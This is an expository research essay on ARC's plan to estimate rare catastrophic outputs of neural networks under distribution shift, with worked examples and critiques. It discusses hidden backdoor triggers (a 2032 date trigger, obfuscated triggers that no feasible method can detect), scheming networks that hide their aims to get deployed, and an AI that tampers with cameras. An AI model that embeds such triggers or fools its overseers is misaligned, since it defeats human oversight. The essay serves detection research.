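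The matrix is an average over inputs, so, like the KL divergence, it gives little weight to rare ones. A feature active with strength s on a fraction p of inputs adds roughly ps² to the activity in its direction. If p is one in a trillion, s has to be a million for the feature to add as much as one active with strength 1 on every input.

Lim and colleagues first tested the idea on a small network by rotating and rescaling its inputs. The more they changed the inputs, the larger the error of an SAE fitted to the original ones. They then tested language models, including GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They fitted it with a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input, and tried it on prompts that tend to make models state falsehoods. Replacing the layer's real output with the transcoder's prediction changed the model's loss by 0.047. After they realigned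 the transcoder's features using about 2,000 activity vectors from the new prompts, which took half a second, the change in loss fell to 0.0014. This repair is quick, but it requires inputs from D′, which don't exist yet if D′ consists of articles from 2032. It also helps only with features that are common enough on D′ to affect the average.

The comparison included a transcoder trained with more weight on unusual samples, which is one obvious way to try to keep it accurate on rare inputs. On the same prompts, it changed GPT-2's loss by 0.052, slightly more than the ordinary transcoder did, and the two were nearly equal on recent web text and financial filings. In a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, the extra weight did improve some measures on the filings. These results provide little evidence on ARC's open question, because the method emphasizes samples that the transcoder reconstructs badly,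 whether or not they are related to a catastrophe.

Other researchers have asked whether SAE features help to recognize a property of unfamiliar inputs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looks at whether a model can tell if a question is answerable. Some features worked well on individual datasets but carried over unevenly to others, and simple classifiers trained directly on the network's activity also varied a lot. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a negative result when they used SAEs to detect harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and Rajamanoharan (2025) could not get a consistent improvement by adding SAEs to simpler methods.

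All of this is indirect evidence about ARC's plan, because the experiments use partial explanations, unlike the ones ARC has in mind, and measure typical behaviour instead of rare outputs. Still, they show that an explanation can match a network very closely on D and be wrong about common behaviour on other inputs. There is no reason to expect such an explanation to do better on outputs that occur once in a trillion inputs.

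### When exact structure carries over

Some descriptions hold for every input, so a shift cannot make them false. For example, ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b for all numbers a and b. If a network's parameters make one part of it compute exactly this, the description is as good on D′ as on D. The account of the ten-parameter network also works on new inputs because it covers every possible input.

But the description has to be true of the network, not just of the task. In a string of nested brackets, a closing bracket always matches the most recent unmatched opening bracket, however deep the nesting. "The network finds that bracket" describes very well what Friedman and colleagues' transformers do at the depths they were trained on. At greater depths the rule is still correct, but the transformers get only about 75% of the predictions right.

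A simplified network can mislead on new inputs even when no training data was used to simplify it. The second layer of these transformers puts almost all its attention on one position, so Friedman and colleagues also tried a version that puts all of it there, which required no data. This approximation was harmless in every test except the one with deeper nesting. There the simplified network did slightly better than the original, so it would have overstated the original's performance.

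Training rarely produces exact values, so the possible size of the error matters in practice. Suppose part of a network computes ReLU(1.001a − b) instead of ReLU(a − b). The results differ by at most 0.001 times the size of a, which is negligible if a is around 1 but can be as large as 1 if a is around 1,000. An approximate description still carries over to D′ if someone can show that its error stays small on all the inputs D′ can produce, except perhaps some that are too rare to matter.

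In the best case, an exact description rules out a catastrophe on every possible input, so the probability of one is zero for any input distribution D′. Otherwise, estimating that probability still requires working out how often D′ produces the inputs on which a catastrophe is possible.

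## What would it mean for an explanation to take the input distribution as an argument?

How often D′ produces dangerous inputs depends on both the network and D′, and a fixed explanation mixes information about the two. We call an explanation π distribution-parametrized if it describes only the network and the estimator G can combine it with a separately supplied D′, calculating a new estimate whenever D′ changes. G(M, π, D′) is then the best guess at the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D′, and a shift in the input distribution changes only the last argument.

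For the engineering assistant with 20 features, a fixed explanation might contain only the product 10⁻⁴⁰. A distribution-parametrized explanation would contain the rule that C marks an action when all 20 features are active, and an account of how each feature depends on the project description. When the new customers arrive, G can combine this account with a description of their projects and find that each feature is now active half the time.

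ARC states the idea most directly in *A Mike's-Eye View*, which proposes using the estimator "together with a description of the relevant input distribution" to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure. ARC's 2026 reply to Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* divides the work similarly. Researchers would learn facts about the data from samples, then explain mechanistically how the network behaves if those facts hold. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that someone who understood why a model does well on the training set could predict when a shift in the input distribution would make it less accurate.

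ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* already defines the input distribution as a separate input to the problem of low probability estimation, but a method could solve that problem by starting from scratch for each distribution. The proposal here is to do the computationally demanding work of explaining the network once, then reuse the explanation for each distribution.

A simple case from *A Mike's-Eye View* shows how this could help. Suppose that inputs are single numbers from a Gaussian distribution D′ whose variance we know but whose mean we don't. We can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the network's average output for that Gaussian. As an invented example, suppose the standard deviation is 1 and the output is catastrophic exactly when the input exceeds 6. If a hundred inputs from D′ average 2, the true mean is probably within about 0.1 of that. The calculated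 probability of catastrophe is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for a mean of 2, 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ for 1.9, and 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ for 2.1. Almost certainly, none of the hundred inputs would produce a catastrophic output. The calculation assumes that D′ is Gaussian as far out as 6, which a hundred samples can't confirm.

### Following a distribution through the layers

ARC's post on tail risk describes a way to do this for a network with many layers, which it calls layer-by-layer activation modelling. The method assumes that the detector C is also a neural network, so M followed by C is one larger network that outputs 0 or 1. This network is a chain of functions f₀, f₁, …, fₙ₋₁, each of which maps one layer's activity to the next layer's. If the input x₀ is random, the activity of every later layer is random too, but its distribution is usually too complicated to write down. The method therefore uses a manageable family of distributions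 for each layer and proceeds as follows.

1. Set P₀ equal to the input distribution.
2. Given the model Pᵢ of layer i, find the member of the next layer's family that best approximates fᵢ(xᵢ) when xᵢ comes from Pᵢ. Call it Pᵢ₊₁.
3. Continue to the last layer. The estimate is the probability that Pₙ gives to the output 1.

The input distribution enters the calculation only at the first step. To apply the explanation to D′, one sets P₀ to D′ and repeats the calculation. This recomputes how active each unit is and how the units vary together, without using any rates measured on D. The unit that computes ReLU(x − 6), which was dormant on D, is still in the calculation and becomes active when the distribution of x shifts upward.

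The quality of the estimate depends on the family of distributions. If the family consists of finite lists of inputs, step 2 runs the network on each input and the answer is exact. But this is ordinary testing, and the estimate is zero unless the list already includes a catastrophic input. ARC wants a red team to be able to specify a broader distribution that gives catastrophic inputs some small probability even if nobody can produce an example.

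Multivariate Gaussians are the simplest such family. Each has a mean for every unit and a covariance for every pair of units. With this family, the method is covariance propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu had already described in their 2022 paper. If "best approximates" means the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution of fᵢ(xᵢ) to the model, then by a standard theorem the best Gaussian is the one with the same means and covariances. A linear step, which multiplies the activity by a matrix W and adds a vector b, turns a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ into one with mean Wμ + b and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. The method therefore handles linear steps exactly, but it introduces errors at the ReLUs.

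### A network with two units

A very small network is enough to show both what the distribution argument does and where it fails. Let

y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂),

and call the output catastrophic when y > 6. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussians with mean m and standard deviation 1. For each of them,

mean of ReLU(x) = mΦ(m) + φ(m),

mean of ReLU(x)² = (m² + 1)Φ(m) + mφ(m),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ(m) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below m.

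When m = 0, these are 0.399 and 0.5, so each unit's output has variance 0.5 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341. The sum of the two outputs, y, has mean 0.798, variance 0.682 and standard deviation 0.826. The threshold of 6 is 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, and a Gaussian variable is at least that far above its mean with probability 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

When both inputs are positive, y is x₁ + x₂, and the sum of two independent standard Gaussians has a standard deviation of √2. The threshold is therefore only 4.24 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a true probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Cases where one input exceeds 6 and the other is negative add about one in a billion. The Gaussian estimate is too low by a factor of about 75,000.

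| Input distribution | Gaussian estimate that y > 6 | True probability | True value divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, mean 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 75,000 |
| Independent, mean 1 | 0.00088 | 0.0023 | 2.7 |
| Independent, mean 2 | 0.076 | 0.079 | 1.03 |
| Mean 0, x₁ always equal to x₂ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0013 | 320 |

Changing the input distribution changes the estimate. When the mean of the inputs rises from 0 to 2, the estimate rises by a factor of about 500 million and comes within 4% of the true value, whereas a fixed explanation that recorded 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ would still give that number. In the last row, each input has the same distribution as in the first row, and only the covariance between the inputs differs. The estimate is about 28,000 times higher than in the first row because the user supplies the covariance as part of the input distribution.

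But the first row shows that using the right input distribution is not enough. In that row, the inputs and the whole network are described correctly, and the method calculates the mean and variance of y exactly. The error comes from treating y as Gaussian. A ReLU turns every negative input into zero, which lowers the variance of its output without changing the large positive values that cause the catastrophe. A Gaussian with this lower variance has much too thin an upper tail.

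An estimator can therefore be useless on D and good on D′. The Gaussian estimate is worst where the catastrophe is rarest, and it improves as a shift makes the catastrophe common. For the 2032 network, a crude method might estimate a one-in-a-trillion probability badly on today's text and still do well on text from 2032, if someone could supply a description of that text. The estimate for the 2032 text would then reveal the danger.

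The family also limits which D′ the user can ask about. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, and each is 10 with probability 1/200, −10 with probability 1/200, and otherwise 0. Each then has mean 0 and variance 1, so the matching Gaussian is the same as in the first row, and the estimated probability that y exceeds 6 is again 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The true probability is about 1%. The engineering assistant has the same problem in a less artificial form. In the weapons programme example, the correlation between any two features is only 0.00008, so the means and covariances of D′ contain almost no information about those requests.

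### What the explanation adds

Covariance propagation uses only the network's parameters and the input distribution, so it doesn't take an explanation as input. An explanation becomes necessary when the network has structure that the default calculation misses. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a circuit that computes (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃) from three random bits. A method that tracks only averages gives each bracket a 1/4 probability of being true and the whole circuit 1/16. The true value is 1/8 because both brackets use x₂, which is a fact the explanation π could include.

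Calculating every covariance in a large network may take too long, so ARC suggests that π could list the ones worth tracking, or name some important three-way correlations. This advice can hold for many input distributions. For example, if each bit in the small circuit is 1 only a tenth of the time, noticing the shared x₂ still corrects the estimate, from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. But a list of covariances is less likely to hold for other distributions if someone chose them by checking which ones matter on D.

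*AlgZoo* contains a better example of distribution-parametrized structure, from a 432-parameter network trained to find the second-largest of ten numbers. The network reads the numbers one at a time. ARC showed from its parameters that one of its 16 neurons holds approximately the maximum of zero and all the numbers before the latest. Another neuron holds approximately the amount by which the latest number raises that maximum. Neither description refers to the input distribution. From the description of the second neuron, one can work out that it is active at the last step about one time in ten for ten independent Gaussian numbers, and at every step for a steadily rising sequence of positive numbers. ARC has no comparable account of most of the network's other neurons, which have denser connections. Its accuracy estimates for the networks in the collection also all assume standard Gaussian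 inputs.

It can be hard to tell whether an explanation has a distribution built in. ARC has also worked on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the final layer is trained. There, π consists of coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, and G uses them to calculate its average output on Gaussian inputs. A version with one ReLU and a polynomial of degree 2 shows the difficulty. For standard Gaussian inputs, the quadratic with the smallest mean squared error is

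ReLU(x) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5x + 0.199(x² − 1).

The quadratic's average on D is 0.399, which is exactly right. Now let D′ have mean −6 and standard deviation 1. The quadratic's average becomes 0.399 − 3 + 0.199 × 36, or about 4.6, while the true average is around 10⁻¹⁰. Each of the three coefficients is an average over D, so they depend on D as well as on the ReLU, and fitting the quadratic to D′ would give different ones. This is not a mistake by ARC, which uses polynomials of much higher degree and designed the method for standard Gaussian inputs. But entering a new distribution into a formula is not enough if the formula was only accurate for the old one.

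### Forgotten computations and impossible activity

ARC considers layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed even for a single, perfectly described distribution. One reason is that each layer's model contains no record of how the network computed that layer. For example, let h be a complicated function that returns 0 on half of all inputs and 1 on the other half, in a pattern that looks random. A network's first layer maps x to the pair (x, h(x)). The second layer recomputes h(x) and outputs 1 if the result matches the first layer's value. The two always match, so the network outputs 1 on every input.

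If h is complicated enough, no simple model of the first layer's activity can represent the connection between x and h(x), so the model treats the copy of h(x) as an independent coin flip. At the second layer, the method compares the recomputed h(x) with this coin flip and estimates that they match half the time, which gives 0.5 when the correct answer is 1. Supplying a different D′ doesn't help, because the network outputs 1 on every input.

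The factor-of-two error multiplies across comparisons. If a catastrophe requires 40 such comparisons to succeed, each with its own function, it happens on every input, but the method estimates its probability at 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. ARC's remedy is for the estimator to detect that both layers compute the same function. It could then treat h(x) as a single coin flip that appears in two places, which gives the right answer without any further understanding of h. But this requires modelling the activity of all the layers together.

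The other difficulty is that a joint model may allow activity that no input can produce. This happens even with the two-unit network. The Gaussian model of ReLU(x) has mean 0.399 and standard deviation 0.584, so it gives about a quarter of its probability to negative values, which a ReLU never outputs. If a later unit triggers a catastrophe whenever this value is negative, the model gives the catastrophe about a 25% chance, though it can't happen. A network could contain many checks that its own activity is consistent. All of them would pass on every real input, so an estimator that predicts some failures could be wrong by any amount.

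One could require the model to include only activity that some input produces. Such a model corresponds to a distribution over inputs, so its estimate is the exact probability of catastrophe for *some* input distribution, not necessarily D′. The estimate is above zero only if that distribution includes a catastrophic input, which may be impossible to find in practice. ARC imagines a set of functions on N inputs. Half the functions return 0 everywhere, the other half return 1 on exactly one input, and ARC supposes that telling the two kinds apart is computationally hard. A reasonable estimate of the average output of such a function is 1/(2N). But an estimator that allows only activity produced by some input would generally have to return zero, because it can't find an input on which the function returns 1.

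ARC concludes that estimates should probably come from high-level properties of the activity, such as its means and covariances, without assuming a complete distribution behind them. These properties might even contradict one another, as long as the estimator has not detected the contradiction. If an estimator takes D′ as an argument, its answer is then less closely tied to D′, because the calculation starts from an actual distribution but may end with a set of numbers that no distribution has.

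### The matching sampling principle

Any tractable method will make errors, so ARC judges whether an estimator is good enough by comparing it with random sampling. Let M_θ be a network with parameters θ, now including the catastrophe detector. An early version of the matching sampling principle requires a short explanation π that lets G estimate the average output of M_θ at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. As *Competing with sampling* points out, this is too easy to satisfy, because π could contain the answer.

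To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second input c, the context, and requires G to estimate the average output over x for a context chosen at random. The explanation π must be fixed before c is drawn. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages, one for each context, which is too many for π to list. The full conjecture is that every architecture M has an estimator G such that, for all parameters θ, there is an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ with the following properties for every tolerance ε > 0.

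- G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is about the time it takes to run the network on 1/ε² random inputs.
- The error is no larger than that of sampling, on average over contexts:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

- G is mechanistic, in ARC's informal sense.

Here E_c and E_x are averages over uniformly random c and x, and Var_x is the variance of the output over x. The right-hand side of the inequality is the average squared error from 1/ε² random samples.

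Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare catastrophes. If M_θ outputs 1 with probability p = 10⁻¹² in every context, the variance is about p, and the inequality allows a typical error of ε√p, or ε × 10⁻⁶. Reducing the error to p requires ε = 10⁻⁶, and therefore enough time for a trillion runs. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on highly structured networks.

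An example in the same post shows how the advantage depends on the case. A circuit takes 100 bits, but only the first ten affect its output, and by chance it outputs 1 on about 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation identifies the ten bits, so G can get the exact answer by checking every combination, while random sampling needs about 10,000 runs to tell 49% from 50%. With time for only 512 runs, G has to treat the unchecked combinations as evenly split and does only slightly better than sampling. No explanation of the circuit's structure could predict the 49%, because it is an accident, so G has to do the checking, which is why ARC asks only for a match in general.

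The conjecture is that π exists, but π is of little use if nobody can find it. A variant therefore requires that the process ARC hopes to run alongside training can find π. The error bound in this variant also averages over the random choices made in training, so it may not hold for a particular trained network.

### Distributions as contexts

The principle takes x to be uniformly random bits, whereas the inputs of interest are texts or images. ARC answers that a generative model can turn random bits into structured inputs. For example, M_θ could be a network that generates animal pictures from noise, followed by a classifier of those pictures. The generator is part of M_θ, so the classifier's input distribution is fixed.

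Moving the settings of the generator from θ into c makes the distribution an argument. Let S_c be a sampler, a program with settings c that turns random bits x into an input for the original network M, and define

M_θ(c, x) = C(M(S_c(x))).

Each c now encodes an input distribution, the distribution of S_c(x) for random x. The average of M_θ(c, x) over x is the probability of catastrophe on that distribution. For the two-unit network, c could be 20 bits that encode the means of x₁ and x₂, and S_c could add Gaussian noise to those means. Since π can't depend on c, it has to describe the network in a way that is useful for distributions nobody has specified yet. Such a π is the distribution-parametrized explanation from the start of the section, and we now have a standard for its accuracy.

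The standard applies only on average over random c, but the distributions people want to ask about are not chosen at random. If c holds the settings of a network that writes text, nearly every random choice of c produces gibberish. An estimator could satisfy the inequality by being accurate on gibberish while being wrong about every sampler that writes readable articles, including articles from 2032. The average loss is a weak guide to rare outputs for the same reason, but here the cases that contribute almost nothing to the average are whole distributions.

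If c has n bits, each context has weight 2⁻ⁿ in the average, so the squared error for one context can be 2ⁿ times the average, and the error itself 2^(n/2) times the typical error. That factor is about 1,000 for the 20-bit description of two means. For a 200-bit description it is about 10³⁰, which is too large to give a useful bound on a probability.

ARC can't simply require accuracy for every c. The context might encode an arbitrary computer program that M_θ runs on x, in which case G would have to estimate the average output of the most awkward program possible with no explanation of how it works. ARC thinks this is too much to ask, and the same problem arises with samplers, which are programs too. (An opponent who picks D′ deliberately could look for just these cases.)

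In its reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC hopes that a network with a trillion parameters will have a single explanation of about the same size that can answer typical questions. It accepts that G may need another n bits of advice to answer a very specific question that takes n bits to describe. A sampler with a billion parameters takes 16 billion bits to describe at 16 bits per parameter, so the extra advice would lengthen the explanation by only about 0.1%, though the advice may still be hard to find.

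Whether n bits are enough depends on where the errors come from. If G's errors on different distributions were like independent draws of Gaussian noise, the largest of 2ⁿ errors would be about √(1.4n) times the typical size. For n = 200 that is 17 times, far below the 10³⁰ times that the average alone permits, and G could make up for it with about 280 times as many runs. ARC reasons similarly about an unluckily chosen θ. It would let G run longer, in proportion to the length of θ, if G could not rely on unverified claims in π.

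Correcting an error that has a definite cause requires advice about that cause. In the example of the weapons programme, the sampler for engineering requests might first pick who is asking and then generate the whole request to suit that person. The estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ lacks the advice that all 20 features depend on this first choice. Stating this takes very few bits and raises the estimate to one in eight million.

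## Would explaining the loss capture the structure that matters for catastrophes?

The advice about the weapons programme is short, but π has to contain it before anyone asks about the new customers. Similarly, if a new distribution D′ activates some circuit in the network, entering D′ into the estimator may not help unless π already describes that circuit. ARC plans to build π while the network trains for low loss on D, and some of the circuits that matter for catastrophes rarely affect that loss.

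ARC has long seen this as a weak point. Its early post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes the search for sufficiently specific explanations as a natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk, because there is no simple intuitive reason to expect the search to be feasible.

### Recording structure as training adds it

Developers carry out every update to a network's parameters, so they could record each one. The process that builds π alongside the network could then use this complete record of training.

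According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, the intended result is that whenever the network learns a fact, the same fact goes into π. Suppose a network has learned that certain compounds make refrigerators work better but ruin the ozone layer, and no human knows this yet. People reviewing a proposal to use the compounds would see nothing wrong with it, but an estimator with access to the fact could count the proposal as catastrophic.

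ARC also argues that a record of structure that lowers the loss should help with questions about catastrophes. A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. A shorter stage, post-training, then turns it into something like the engineering assistant. The model doesn't work as an assistant during pre-training, but it develops nearly all the abilities an assistant needs. An explanation of why the model predicts text well would have to cover those abilities, so a short further stage might turn that explanation into an explanation of the assistant. Matolcsi, who reports this argument from his time at ARC, accepts that it could work in theory.

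The argument is convincing for the abilities a catastrophe requires. A network that starts designing weapons in 2032 needs knowledge of engineering and the ability to plan and to infer the date, and each of these helps it predict ordinary text. But the link between them, which makes the network start designing weapons when it infers that the year is 2032, may not help with prediction at all. An explanation of the loss could therefore cover every ability and still omit this link.

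Finding the explanation is a separate problem. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano is encouraged that people have found thousands of interesting phenomena in mathematics by hand and have reliably been able to explain them by hand too. Gradient descent, the usual procedure for training networks, now finds far more complex phenomena, and he hopes that a suitable search by gradient descent can also explain them.

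Matolcsi offers a possible counterexample, the Hadamard conjecture. It states that for every multiple of four there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple heuristic argument for it and found none. ARC therefore has to believe that it is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

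### Why the finished network may not be enough

ARC watches training because of the program scrambling mentioned earlier, which cryptographers call indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, nobody can tell their scrambled versions apart with a feasible amount of computation.

A standard type of cryptographic argument shows how this could hide a trigger. It uses a pseudorandom generator g, which turns a 128-bit key into 256 bits that no feasible test can distinguish from random bits. It also uses three networks, padded to the same length.

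1. The first has no trigger.
2. The second behaves catastrophically if its input contains a key k with g(k) = y, where y is a random string of 256 bits.
3. The third has the same trigger, but its developer chose a key k first and then set y = g(k).

The function g has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs, and there are 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so a random y is almost certainly not an output of g. In that case no key can set off the second network's trigger, so the first two networks always behave identically and nobody can tell their scrambled versions apart. The second and third networks differ only in whether y is random or came from g. Nobody can feasibly detect that difference, and scrambling the networks can't make it easier to detect. So nobody can tell the scrambled first network from the scrambled third, even though the third has a working trigger, unless they saw the developer choose the key.

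So no efficient method can find the triggers in every finished network. ARC concludes that robust monitoring of a network's internals requires watching its training. But the argument concerns the worst case, and gradient descent doesn't run a scrambling program. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces networks this hard to analyse. The argument also doesn't show that watching training is enough. A complete record of training is an enormous list of small changes to the network's parameters, and it may be very hard to work out what structure those changes produce.

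Watching a model's training also has to start early. Matolcsi imagines ARC finishing its method and taking it to a company that now only post-trains a base model from 2024. He thinks ARC would see this as possibly fatal to the plan and might have to ask the company to train a new model.

### Train and explain

*Competing with sampling* states the idea as a conjecture, the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle. A training algorithm T takes a random seed s, which fixes the initial parameters and the random choices of training data, and returns the trained parameters θ = T(s). An explaining algorithm E takes the same seed and returns an explanation π = E(s). Because E has the seed, it can replay training and inspect every update.

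The conjecture is that each architecture has an estimator G such that every training algorithm T has a matching algorithm E that produces explanations. E's running time must be at most a constant multiple of T's, and G, using E's explanations, must match the accuracy of sampling on average over seeds and contexts. The basic principle, which requires only that a good explanation π exists, is the special case in which T and E both have unlimited computation, so T can search for the parameters that are hardest for G and E can search for the explanation that helps G most.

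The order of the claims matters because E may depend on T in any way. If T uses no randomness, it always returns the same network, so E could have a finished explanation written into its code and print it. For this T, the conjecture again amounts only to the claim that a good explanation exists. If T uses a long random seed, E can't store an explanation for every possible outcome and has to work one out from the run. Even then, the conjecture is only that a suitable E exists, and it gives no way to write one. To use the idea, ARC needs a general method for turning a training procedure such as gradient descent into an explaining procedure.

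For networks with a single wide hidden layer in which only the final layer is trained, ARC believes it can learn the polynomial coefficients that make up π in parallel with gradient descent. When it published the conjecture, it had not finished the estimator that uses them. The 2026 overview acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem that requires identifying structure and passing it to an estimator. It adds that it would be "a huge red flag" if ARC continued to fail on simple examples.

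### What an explanation with limited capacity would leave out

Matolcsi's objections, which ARC recommended to its readers, concern ARC's plan when he left in January 2025. At that time, ARC intended to define an objective that scores explanations, then run a search to improve π's score. The search's compute budget would be some percentage of the computation used to train the network. The search would find the easiest and most important parts of the explanation first, and ARC hoped that by the time the budget ran out, π would cover every part of the network that could hide deception. Matolcsi calls the problem of directing the search to the right parts "capacity allocation" and considers it crucial and unsolved.

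His main example is a network that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has learned no theory connecting the two. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. An objective that rewards such improvements could therefore lead the search to rediscover Newton's physics, which the network never learned. This sort of work could take an unlimited amount of computation, and the search might run out of compute before it reaches anything related to deception.

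One remedy would be to reward the search only for explaining what the network itself understands, but Matolcsi doubts that anyone can define this. He thinks the notion of understanding makes no sense for the tiny networks that pick the second-largest number in a list.

ARC's other idea was to work backwards from the catastrophe detector C, by treating M and C as a single network and explaining why that network so rarely outputs 1. This should direct the search to the parts of M that C responds to, so the search would not cover the Moon unless the Moon was relevant to a catastrophe. But according to Matolcsi, ARC had no method for tracing the signal back through C.

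A commenter on his post argued that gradient descent already solves a similar problem. A network has too few parameters to memorize everything, and training determines which facts it memorizes and which it derives from something more general, based only on what lowers the loss. An objective for explanations might make the same trade-offs.

Matolcsi replied that lowering the loss directs capacity to whatever improves performance. Scheming, in which a network hides its aims so that people will deploy it, may be irrelevant to performance in training, and explaining it may not make the rest of π any simpler. The objective would have to make π explain scheming while using no capacity on anything else that is irrelevant to performance. The lethality feature, which ARC's own objective would leave out, is a small example of this problem.

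Whether scheming is irrelevant to explaining the loss is debatable. Suppose a network infers that it is in training, judges that good behaviour will lead to deployment, and therefore answers a request well. The first two steps cause the good answer, so they seem to belong in any explanation of the low loss. But on D they always lead to a good answer, so an explanation that replaces them with the fixed rule "answer well" predicts exactly the same loss.

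Only the requirement that estimates be mechanistic excludes this shortcut. A mechanistic estimator can't use the rule just because the network has always followed it so far. It has to derive from the parameters why the two steps always end the same way, and that derivation includes the network's inference that it is in training.

Matolcsi raises a similar worry about explanations in terms of goals. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and the owners see only what the cameras show. "The system is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" is an equally good explanation of the footage whether the system protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. People explain most of the human world this way. For example, a shop has food because its staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves. Matolcsi therefore doesn't think π can avoid such steps entirely, and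 he knows of no rule for how many to allow.

In 2025 ARC could not completely rule out the shortcut, because it expected to accept some facts about computation without explaining them. For example, ARC suggested in a 2024 overview that the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess might have no explanation beyond matching an observed average. If π can include the queen's value as an unexplained fact, it is hard to say why it should not also include "the network tells the truth".

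These objections stem from how much there is to explain. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, Matolcsi recalls that outsiders asked him whether explaining everything a model does was clearly impossible, and that he had no answer. An ARC researcher who responded to his post in 2025 largely agreed that the goal was incredibly daunting, but still thought it was promising. The difficulty doesn't show that the plan will fail, but it does mean that the plan needs some evidence of progress.

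### From explaining the loss to explaining the model

In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC replied in the same discussion that the plan had changed and that ARC no longer accepts bare facts about computation. It should be possible to predict mechanistically how much less likely a chess model is to win against a given opponent after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing out a comparable number of games. ARC still intends to learn facts about the data from samples, but no other facts.

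The other change is that ARC now imagines a family of estimators G_m(X | π), where m is the amount of computation the estimator may use, instead of a single estimator G(X | π). If X is a quantity chosen at random, such as the average output of a network with random parameters, π can be empty and G_m should still be accurate. If X is highly structured, π describes the structure and leaves out unstructured details, and G_m accounts for more of those details as m grows. In the earlier example of a circuit that depends on only ten of its 100 input bits, π identifies the ten bits and G_m uses its computation to check their combinations.

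On this plan, the explaining process learns π during training to make sense of the model itself, not to answer a particular question. The reply concludes that this part of the plan no longer needs anything like capacity allocation. (A similar choice remains in deciding which facts about the data to learn.) In the gravity example, the search doesn't have to look for Newton's theory, because the network contains no structure that connects the apples to the Moon.

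The target has therefore moved from the loss to the model. When the target is the loss on D, leaving out a circuit makes the explanation worse only to the extent that the circuit affects that loss, which may be hardly at all. When the target is the model, π has to help with typical questions about the network, which is a much broader test but may still miss a rare trigger. Suppose a trigger matters only for contexts that contain a particular 40-bit string. About one random context in a trillion contains that string, so an explanation that omits the trigger still does almost perfectly on random questions.

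*Competing with sampling* outlines a different way of scoring π, based on compression, that would avoid this. A program is efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can reconstruct it in time proportional to the original's length. The first step is to find an estimator that needs no explanation for programs that are not efficiently compressible. For any other program, π is the compressed version, and the estimator works from that. The intuition is that any structure that could mislead the estimator would also have made the program compressible.

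Under this approach, a circuit's importance depends on how many bits it takes to describe, however rarely it fires. Suppose a trigger circuit has a million parameters of 16 bits each, and its structure lets us describe it in 4 million bits instead of 16 million. Leaving that structure out of π adds 12 million bits to the description, whether the circuit fires on every input or on none. But in a network with a trillion parameters, this is less than a millionth of the total length. An estimator that is reliable only when no *significant* compression remains might therefore offer no guarantee about this circuit.

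The requirement of quick reconstruction is also essential. AlphaZero is a network that learned board games by playing against itself, without human data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random seed determine all its parameters, so in principle a short program describes it completely. But running that program repeats the whole training, and reading it reveals nothing about how AlphaZero plays. *A Mike's-Eye View* suggests that π might consist of a series of programs, each longer and faster to run than the one before.

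The reply clarifies the plan but doesn't show that it works. Nobody has shown that a suitable π exists for a large trained network, or how large m must be for the remaining details to stop mattering. According to the post that proposes the compression approach, it is unclear whether a process running alongside training would have time to find the compression. The reply does make failure easier to recognize, because if ARC can't explain a network in a purely computational setting, such as one with a fully specified input distribution, it can no longer attribute the failure to unexplainable facts about the world.

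### A trigger that never fires in training

The 2032 trigger is a good test of all this, because a circuit that never fires gets no direct attention from training. Suppose the network's output is

f(x) + a × ReLU(u(x) − b),

where f(x) is the ordinary output, u(x) measures the evidence that the year is 2032, and the second term produces the catastrophe. If u(x) is below b for every training input, the second term is always zero, and it stays zero when a or b changes slightly. The derivative of the loss with respect to both parameters is then zero, so gradient descent leaves them alone. (Many developers also shrink all parameters a little at each step, whatever the parameters do.) The trigger's own effect on the loss therefore can't have shaped it.

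Training can still shape the circuit indirectly. Inferring the date helps to predict text, so training builds u(x) for that purpose. The second term may feed into planning machinery that the network uses for other tasks. The circuit may also have fired early in training, when the network's estimates of the date were worse. Or the good behaviour may depend on the check, as in Xu's example of the system that waits for day 50. In that case, the network computes on every input that day 50 has not come, and behaves well for that reason.

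In these cases the updates contain the relevant structure, and the argument from parallel training applies. E can record how u(x) works and what happens when it exceeds b. Given a description of text from 2032, G can then infer that u(x) exceeds b on almost every input. Hilton hopes that such a branch will not be too hard to remove once researchers find it.

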